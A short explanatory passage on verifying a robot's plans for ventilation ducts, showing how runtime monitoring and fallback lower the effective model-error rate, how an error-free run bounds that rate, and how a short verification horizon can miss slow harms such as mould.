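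The benefit is that, between stretches, the robot can look at duct 1 again and start the next proof from a fresh observation. It can also stop if the monitor has found a mismatch, rather than continue to act on the faulty model. If monitoring and fallback prevent nine out of ten model errors from doing harm, the effective ε falls to 0.0001, and the bound for 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

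Monitoring also provides some evidence about ε. If the model were wrong at 0.1 per cent of steps, a run of 3,000 steps without an error would have a probability of only about 5 per cent. After such a run, an engineer can be fairly confident that ε is below 0.001, provided that future steps resemble the past ones and that the sensors would have detected any error.

A short horizon can also hide harm that builds up slowly. The verifier must therefore also prove that, at the end of each stretch, the system can still reach a safe state, but this proof covers only harms that the model contains. If a slow fan causes mould that takes months to grow, and the model has no fluent for mould, a verifier with a one-hour horizon will approve the plan for every hour while the mould grows.
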